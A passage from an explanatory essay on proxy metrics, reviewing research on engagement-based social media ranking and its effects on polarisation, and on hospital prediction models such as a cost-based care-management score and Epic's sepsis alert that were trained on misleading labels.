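Engagement with political posts may be especially likely to diverge from what users want, because people with extreme views engage more. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues tested this in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), with hundreds of people who read ranked lists of news. Each click raised an article's popularity by one point. One version of the ranking added 100 more points when a reader highlighted the article, and ranked news separately for left-wing, centrist and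 right-wing readers. This version led people to read more extreme and polarised news than a neutral version did.

In that experiment, the most active readers pushed their favourite articles up the list, and less extreme readers then clicked on them because they were near the top. Engagement therefore reflected what an active minority wanted better than what the typical reader wanted. X's ranker may be less prone to this bias than a popularity list because it predicts each person's own behaviour. The experiment changed the reward for highlighting and the degree of personalisation at the same time, so only simulations could separate their effects.

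### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on users' answers. They scored a post 1 if the user wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them. For each user, they chose the ten highest-scoring posts from the roughly twenty already collected. The simulated feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement timeline, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

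Much of this improvement came from showing readers fewer posts from their political opponents, which accounted for almost all of the drop in partisanship. Hostility fell because the new timeline had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new timeline did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with engagement ranking. People might enjoy such a feed more while hearing less from those they disagree with.

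Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion on Facebook, where ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to their own group and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be more deliberate than other kinds of group loyalty. If so, asking people to reflect would not remove it.

The small pool of posts also limits what the simulation can show. After removing duplicates, each user had about 18 posts and wanted nearly two-thirds of them, so about 11 posts typically tied for the ten places in the feed. The researchers broke ties at random. When they broke ties against posts hostile to political opponents, the feed contained much less hostility without showing people more posts from their own side. A platform with thousands of candidates might do better, because it could look for civil posts by opponents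 that users would be happy to read.

Survey answers are also proxies for what users want. Participants had to say whether they wanted to be shown posts "like" a given one, and "like" could refer to its subject, tone or author. Someone might say no to a post about a war because it is upsetting but still want to know about the war, or say yes to serious journalism and then scroll past it every day. The survey took about half an hour, and although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, they could not rule out that fatigue affected the answers.

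Using stated preference at scale would add another source of error. Platforms rarely have a survey answer for a particular post, so they would have to train a model to predict one. Ranking by those predictions would favour posts that the model overrates, just as ranking by predicted engagement does. Writers would also learn which posts people approve of in surveys, and some would imitate those posts without making their own any more useful.

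A platform can combine engagement data with users' stated preferences. In earlier work, Milli and two co-authors developed a method that uses engagement only to the extent that it predicts stated preference. The audit suggests trying this first on political posts, where the two measures differed most clearly. Companies can also target particular harms directly. Northwestern University (2026) reported that a feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users cut exposure to toxic posts, while people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

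### Changes since 2023

The ranker that Milli and colleagues audited no longer runs X's feed. In 2023 Twitter's engineers chose hundreds of features by hand, such as a post's age and whether it contained an image. X published a replacement in early 2026 that learns from each user's history of likes, replies and shares, as heise online explained in *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The number of predictions has also grown from ten in April 2023 to about sixty. The audit's percentages may not hold for the new system.

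The basic objective has changed less. In its documentation from May 2026, X still described the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, but the weight on each action has changed. In the formula Twitter first published in 2023, a reply had 27 times the weight of a repost and 54 times the weight of a like, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The company soon halved the weight on replies to 13.5, a figure Landian News listed in *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. By August 2026 the weight on replies was 5, ten times that of a like, but it was 20 for original posts when the author and the reader follow each other. The higher weight favours conversation between acquaintances over arguments with strangers.

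X also gives considerable weight to one form of stated preference, the "not interested" button. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the button's weight went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. Over the same months, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, while the weight on copying a link stayed at 20. Only relative weights affect the order of posts, and the penalty grew relative to copying a link but shrank slightly relative to a like.

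In November, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. The labels are a defence against adversarial Goodhart. According to X, the ranker ignores predicted replies to a post labelled as fishing for replies. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because one of the switches that control it is not in the public code.

Some newer feeds give users part of the control over ranking. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets people inspect and change how it ranks posts. DiResta and Kramer also report that Meta, which had long said that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, agreed with the attorneys general of almost all US states to add new features and settings for teenagers.

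## Experiments that change how feeds are ranked

The audit by Milli and colleagues could not detect lasting effects on moods and opinions. Researchers have looked for these effects by changing what people see for weeks or months and then surveying them. The results differ, partly because the experiments changed different things.

### What random assignment can isolate

When feeds are assigned at random, the two groups start out alike on average, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the feed. But such an experiment shows only the effect of changing one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same. In late 2020, 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month, and one of the largest feed experiments included about one in 10,000 of them. Participants with calmer feeds still had friends and relatives with ordinary ones. Politicians who won attention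 by insulting their opponents had no reason to stop, since almost all of their followers could still see the insults. If a platform changed the feed for everyone, people who post might adapt, which could enlarge the effect or undo it. Experiments also miss effects that take years to develop or that occurred before the experiment began.

The ranking software can adapt too. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to get users to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a random group of users, the platform promoted clips of celebrities urging people to sleep. The group's late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their use stayed higher for weeks afterwards, which a test that ended with the campaign would have missed. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing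 some people too few celebrity videos, learned this from their response to the clips, and kept showing them more.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on experiments around the November 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

In one experiment, people given a chronological feed instead of the usual one spent much less time on both platforms, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less incivility. Princeton SPIA (2023) reported no significant change in users' polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

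*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes another experiment, which removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less. Their opinions did not detectably change, but they knew less about the news.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested a popular theory that feeds divide people by showing them mostly content from their own side. For three months, they gave about half of the 23,377 participants a feed that ranked posts lower if they came from friends, groups or pages that shared the participant's political leaning. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what this half saw, compared with 53.7% for the rest.

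Nyhan and colleagues then compared the two groups on eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). Seven differences were no larger than 0.03 SD. The eighth, for votes and views of the candidates, was 0.056 SD and less precise. None was statistically significant, and they could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight attitudes.

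The feeds had changed less than one would expect from the headline figure. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw. Although the experiment greatly changed whom people heard from, it barely changed how much hostility they saw. Uncivil content fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of views, or about one item fewer a day.

Nyhan and colleagues warned that adding like-minded content might have a larger effect than removing it, and that their design couldn't capture the effects of earlier years on Facebook. However, they found no evidence that the results differed by how long people had been members.

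### Hiding hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) directly changed the amount of hostility in users' feeds. *Science* published a later version in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users completed a ten-day experiment with a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds at the start.

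After three days of ordinary feeds, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Exposure to flagged posts fell by 91% in the first group and rose by 23% in the second. All outcomes below are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Difference from the control group | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
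|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, surveyed in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees of warmth, so the true effect could be anywhere from near zero to about twice the estimate. But the two groups moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. The changes in anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the experiment. Nobody has measured how long the change in warmth lasted.

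Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and concluded that any effect was probably small, but their data are too imprecise to support that. People who saw more flagged posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. Even this doubling was not statistically significant, and a platform would care about much smaller changes.

The experiment also doesn't show that engagement ranking favours hostile posts. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts drew no more than unflagged ones. If X's ranker increased hostility, it may have done so mainly by showing people more political posts.

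### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used X's existing feeds without altering them. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users to either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85% of the 4,965 people in the main sample said they had mostly or always complied.

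Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment could test both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. The table shows where each group ended up.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
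| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on raised engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction. Opinions shifted by 4.7 percentage points on policy priorities and 5.5 on the Trump investigations, and an index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Republicans and independents appear to account for most of the change. Affective polarisation, party loyalty and well-being did not change significantly.

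Among the 3,759 people who began on the algorithmic feed, turning it off did not significantly change any of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from accounts they did not follow, including those of conservative activists, and some users started following them. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, so users who switched to it still saw posts from the activists they had followed.

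The data support part of this explanation. People who turned the algorithm on became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts. In a small sample of the chronological feeds that participants would have seen at the end of the study, the feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

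But the people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may respond differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits and still found the difference, though they acknowledge that personality could contribute. Their explanation would also account for the Meta results, because nearly everyone in those experiments had already used an algorithmic feed for years.

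#### Is a change of opinion a harm?

People change their minds after reading a newspaper or arguing with a friend, and someone who becomes more worried about inflation has not obviously been harmed. To count the shift as a harm, a critic would have to show, for example, that it rested on false beliefs or that users would reject it if they knew how it came about. Survey answers about priorities can't show either. Another useful test is whether the same critic would object to an equal shift in the liberal direction.

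The study's findings on feed content are more relevant to harm. Posts by news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while entertainment rose from 42.4% to 51.6%. This shift could leave users less informed, or it could be what they prefer.

It is also unclear how much of the political shift came from the proxy metric. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, which is consistent with X ranking by engagement. But Gauthier and colleagues point out that such effects also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and comparing two whole feeds cannot separate the two causes. They also cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favouring right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company.

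### Five alternative rankers

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankers meant to improve feeds, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people, including a control group of 2,729. For everyone else, a browser extension applied one of the rankers to Facebook, X and Reddit, and each person had the same ranker on every platform they used.

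The table shows each ranker's effects compared with the control group. Polarisation and experiences are in standard deviations (SD), and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Change to the feed | Polarisation | Reported experiences | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
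| Raise constructive posts, lower toxic ones | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Add posts that challenge political stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add political posts likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add news from reliable sources | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

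Polarisation fell by about 0.03 SD overall. On the warmth scale, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, although this change was not significant by itself. People felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by about the same amount. It is debatable whether cooler feelings towards one's own party are an improvement.

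All five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, but they shared a control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. Stray and colleagues had also registered ten primary outcomes. If the rankers had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 40%. The agreement with Piccardi and colleagues' findings makes chance a less likely explanation.

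Participants reported slightly worse experiences on questions such as whether they had recently learned something useful on each platform or seen something that affected them negatively. The decline came mainly from the two rankers that added news and stereotype-challenging posts. Both replaced or diluted content from accounts people had chosen to follow, and news is often unpleasant. General well-being changed by −0.003 SD (95% confidence interval roughly −0.04 to +0.03). The extra news did not make people measurably better informed.

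The published time figures for all five rankers are almost identical to those for the first two combined, which is suspicious because the fourth ranker cut time on X by half a minute. A simple average of the five separate results gives changes of −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit, which are in the same directions as the published figures but smaller.

Participants spent only about three minutes a day on X on desktop computers, and the second ranker added nearly half a minute while reducing polarisation. Even so, the increase suggests that X had not already maximised the time people spend, because any change to its feed should then have reduced that time. On Facebook, the same ranker reduced viewing time by about 7%, so a company that judged its feed by time would probably reject it.

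The extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media, which probably made the effects smaller. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey, although those who dropped out did not differ detectably between groups. That survey took place in January, after three to four months of altered feeds, so the study provides less evidence about six months of exposure than its length suggests.

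### Two readings of the results

The Meta experiments and the well-being results from X and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge can be read as evidence that ranking has little effect on people's attitudes or well-being. But the studies disagree partly because they changed the feed by different amounts. Nyhan and colleagues removed about one uncivil item a day, while Piccardi and colleagues removed roughly 15 flagged posts from the 158 that participants viewed. The two studies used different definitions of hostile content, but only the second tested a large reduction in it.

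The results are also closer than labels such as "no effect" and "significant effect" imply. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 SD, which is smaller than the 0.03 SD bound on most of Nyhan and colleagues' estimates. Still, Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook study could detect a change in polarisation of about 0.019 SD among its participants, so it would probably have found an effect as large as Stray and colleagues'. Changing whom people hear from seems to matter less than changing how hostile the posts are.

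The effects may instead be small but persistent, and matter because so many people use feeds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge supports the idea that they persist, since polarisation was still lower after several months, though only while the altered feeds continued. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation, which involves the accounts people follow, suggests how an effect could outlast its cause.

There is less evidence that the effects grow. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, people who turned the algorithm on ended up close to its established users within seven weeks. On policy priorities, for example, the figures were 42.5% and 43.3%. This is what one would expect if the effect appeared within weeks and then levelled off, but it could be a coincidence, because the two groups had originally chosen different feeds.

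Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-degree effect as reversing two and a half years of change, because US polarisation rose by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades. This comparison conveys the size of the effect but does not show that feeds caused the rise. The rise over the full 40 years was about 24 degrees, and 1.5 degrees is about 6% of that. A change applied to everyone might have a larger effect, as Stray and colleagues expect, because friends and writers would change too, but none of these experiments measured that.

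The results so far best support the conclusion that substantial changes in a feed's hostility have small effects on political feelings and no detectable effect on well-being. Extending each experiment could show which interpretation is more accurate.

| Experiment to extend | Result favouring "ranking does little" | Result favouring "small effects persist and matter" |
|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | New users' attitudes stay the same over several years | A difference appears among new users and widens each year |
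| Piccardi and colleagues | Warmth returns to its old level soon after the feed does | Warmth remains higher months later |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Opinions drift back after people leave the algorithm | Opinions stay shifted until people unfollow the accounts they found through it |
| Stray and colleagues | The effect stays near 0.03 SD when whole communities change rankers | The effect grows as friends and writers adapt |

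The last of these requires a platform's cooperation. The platform could assign whole regions to different rankers, so that most of a participant's friends and many of the writers they read would have the same ranker as the participant. For example, X could isolate the effect of the proxy metric by cutting only the weight on predicted replies in randomly chosen regions. A year later, it could survey users there about their well-being and whether they thought their time on X was well spent.

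## Health predictions trained on the wrong target

Hospitals use software to predict which patients will become seriously ill. Medical records contain bills, diagnosis codes, test results and doctors' orders, but no entry for whether a patient needs help. A developer therefore has to choose a label, the entry in past records that the model learns to predict. The label is a proxy metric, and a model can predict it very accurately but still fail to predict the intended outcome. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that such a model can even pass formal tests of fairness.

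Researchers can isolate a proxy's effect more cleanly in training labels than in recommender feeds, because anyone who has the training records can swap one label for another and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide which patients to consider. By industry estimates from 2019, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used tools.

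The software took a year of each patient's insurance claims, excluding race, and predicted how much the patient would cost the following year. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients with the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

Outside researchers can rarely see how commercial software works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the label and the scores. They linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to those patients' later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. If the score *R* measured health *H* equally well for both groups, Black and White patients with the same score would be equally sick on average:

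E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White]

They ran the same test with cost in place of health.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the cut-off for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The software predicted patients' costs accurately but not their health. Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination still kept some from getting treatment. Because the software predicted cost, it tended to rank Black patients below equally sick White patients.

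To show the size of the gap, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No real model could make those swaps, because they rely on knowing how sick each patient turned out to be. The researchers trained three models in the same way on different labels, and comparing these models is a better guide to what a new label can achieve. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

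| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. With the same number of places, the programme covered about 40% more of the illness but about a quarter less of the spending, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme partly to control costs. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice of label, and the rest of the industry had made the same choice.

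Doctors did little to correct the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each score level. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. On past records, replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a drop of 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues described the new label as a first step towards a later release.

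The audit shows that the software sent help to the wrong people, but it did not measure what happened to the patients who missed out. Giving a place to a sicker patient takes it from a healthier one, so the harm is the difference in how much the two would have benefited. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, but the audit did not test this.

### When more data makes predictions worse

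Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that giving a model more information can worsen its predictions of the true outcome when the label is a biased proxy. Developers often give a model all the information they have because they expect it to ignore whatever is useless.

Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses and the same need for care. One lives near a good clinic and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $8,000. A model given only their diagnoses predicts $10,000 for both and correctly ranks them equally. If the developer adds last year's spending, the predictions move towards $12,000 and $8,000. They are now more accurate about cost, but the model wrongly ranks the first patient as needier.

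The general rule compares the new input's correlation with the label to its correlation with the intended outcome, both calculated among people who are alike on the model's other inputs. If the correlations have opposite signs, or if the correlation with the intended outcome is zero but the input still changes the predictions, the model predicts the intended outcome better without the input. The proof assumes that the input affects the prediction linearly. If the label differs from the intended outcome only by independent random noise, extra information generally helps, as developers expect.

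Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released to mimic the real records. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and a smaller one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients. A developer who can't replace a bad label can therefore limit the damage by removing inputs, but must know which ones to remove. That usually requires data on the intended outcome for at least some patients, or a good theory of how the label differs from that outcome.

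Changing the label a model is trained on can also correct a bias in medical practice. Slides published by the National Academies describe an example involving knee X-rays. Doctors' severity grades left a large racial gap in pain unexplained, which suggested that the cause lay outside the knee. When researchers trained a model on patients' reports of pain instead of doctors' grades, it detected signs in the X-rays that accounted for much of the gap.

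Developers still often design these health tools to predict spending, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues wrote in 2024. Adebamowo and colleagues want ethics committees to make researchers justify their choice of target before a study begins.

### A sepsis alarm that followed doctors' suspicions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US patients, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of the condition. It gives each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 20 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

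Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In an early evaluation, University of Michigan researchers found that it detected few cases that doctors had missed but raised alerts for one in five hospitalised patients (MedCity News, 2021).

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues investigated why in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They examined 77,582 stays at the university's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They recalculated the model's performance using only the scores it had produced before certain points in each stay.

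| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | Not reported | 6% |
| Before any order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.53 means that the model was barely better than a coin toss at telling which of two patients would develop sepsis. About 5% of the patients it flagged before any order went on to develop sepsis, the same share a hospital would get by flagging patients at random. Some accounts misread the AUCs as the share of patients whom the model caught. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, for example, writes that the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, falling to 63% and then 53%.

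The pattern suggests that the model had partly learned to detect doctors' suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and both orders enter the patient's record. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so ordering them could raise the score. If the patient met the formal criteria an hour later, a standard evaluation would count the higher score as an early warning, even though the doctor had already acted. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

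Some of the drop in Epic's performance occurs because any model has less data early on, which makes sepsis harder to predict. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used data such as vital signs and nurses' assessments. Its AUC fell from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before any order, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Reliance on orders may therefore account for only the additional decline in Epic's model.

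Version 1 therefore had two faults. Its AUC of 0.62 before patients met the criteria was poor, which is ordinary inaccuracy. Its evaluations also used the wrong target, rewarding agreement with a sepsis label when hospitals wanted to learn about cases they had not yet noticed.

Epic disputed the implication that the model was useless. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that organisations using the same model in different workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Outcomes could improve even if doctors usually suspect sepsis first, since an alert might prompt a colleague to act faster. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in how soon patients received antibiotics.

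#### Alert fatigue

When most alerts are false, staff start to ignore them, including the ones that matter. This is known as alert fatigue. A false alert can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics or take a nurse away from a sicker patient.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared hospitals three weeks before and three weeks after their first COVID-19 cases. The number of patients fell by 35%, but the model's daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. Many of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct, but even correct alerts add to the workload of an overstretched ward.

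### Version 2 and its two scores

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Version 2's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. At a threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients version 2 flagged developed sepsis, about twice the rate for version 1.

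Version 2 also seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers excluded scores produced after the first relevant order, its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. For the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors acted, depending on the health system.

The alerts were live during the study, so some may have prompted the tests and antibiotics that later defined a case as sepsis. This would have made the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to version 2, which suggests that any such effect was small.

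The number of alerts remains a problem. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of a sepsis prediction model on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where staff couldn't see the scores. The model's AUC was 0.86 when measured per hospital stay but 0.62 when measured per prediction. There were about 6 false alerts for each true one when counted per stay, and about 24 when counted per prediction.

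An invented example with four patients shows how one model can earn both scores. The alert threshold is 25.

| Patient | Time in hospital | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several days | 10 up to hour 16, then 40 | Sepsis begins at hour 20 |
| B | Several days | 30 throughout | No sepsis |
| C | 4 hours | 5 throughout | No sepsis |
| D | 4 hours | 5 throughout | No sepsis |

The per-stay method gives each patient one score. For patients with sepsis, this is their highest score in the eight hours before the sepsis began. For everyone else, it is their highest score at any time. Patient A gets 40 and the others get 30, 5 and 5, so the model ranks all four correctly and its AUC is a perfect 1. It flags A and B, giving one false alert for each true one.

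The per-prediction method tests whether the scores, checked every hour from hour 2, predict who will develop sepsis within eight hours. From hour 12 to hour 19, that patient is A. Patients C and D have gone home by then, so A can be compared only with B. B has the higher score in the first five of those eight hours and A in the last three, so the average AUC is 3/8, or about 0.38. B is also above the threshold at all 18 checks up to hour 19, while A is above it at three, which makes six false alerts for each true one.

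The same things happened in Tuttle and colleagues' data. The median patient without sepsis stayed for less than five hours, which left little time for false alarms and made the per-stay score look better. The per-stay method also ignored misleading scores that patients with sepsis received earlier in their stay.

The better measure depends on how a hospital uses the model. If it uses the score to put patients on a watch list, the per-stay figures are more suitable. The per-prediction figures are closer to what a nurse experiences when each high score triggers a new alert. Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the per-prediction AUC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

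The figure of 0.62 may not apply everywhere. Tuttle and colleagues tested the model without local tuning, whereas Wong and colleagues tested tuned versions and found per-prediction AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when predicting 12 hours ahead. But the two studies found similar numbers of alerts per case.

Version 2 still has a questionable label. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a standard definition. As these studies applied it, Sepsis-3 counts a case only if doctors order a culture and antibiotics, so it excludes patients whose sepsis nobody recognised. The label may also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers showed 153 clinicians descriptions of real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In Tuttle and colleagues' study,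 the median alert came 2 hours before that point. If the clinicians were right, a typical alert would arrive 5 hours after treatment should have started, though sepsis is easier to recognise in a written case than on a busy ward.

### TREWS and lower mortality

Other sepsis alarms have better evidence on mortality, the outcome that matters most. Roy Adams and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University followed the use of the university's Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) in five hospitals over two years, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022). Mirugwe reports that the study found lower mortality from sepsis, shorter organ failure and faster antibiotic treatment.

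A better label may not be the reason TREWS succeeded, because TREWS and Epic's model also differ in their training data, the hospitals that used them and the support that staff received. Mirugwe gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped to design TREWS. If that is right, Epic's model might have done better with similar help.

Adams and colleagues also didn't randomly assign patients to TREWS or ordinary care. For the mortality result, they compared patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts waited longer. They adjusted for how sick the patients were, but a ward that responds quickly to alerts may also give better care in other ways.

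There is similar evidence for COMPOSER, a model developed at the University of California San Diego. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) reports that deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17%, after two emergency departments introduced it. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes in those departments caused the fall, but a fall of that size would mean about one fewer death for every 53 sepsis patients, which could justify many false alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether version 2 of Epic's model reduced deaths.

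## Counting detected polyps and cancers instead of health outcomes

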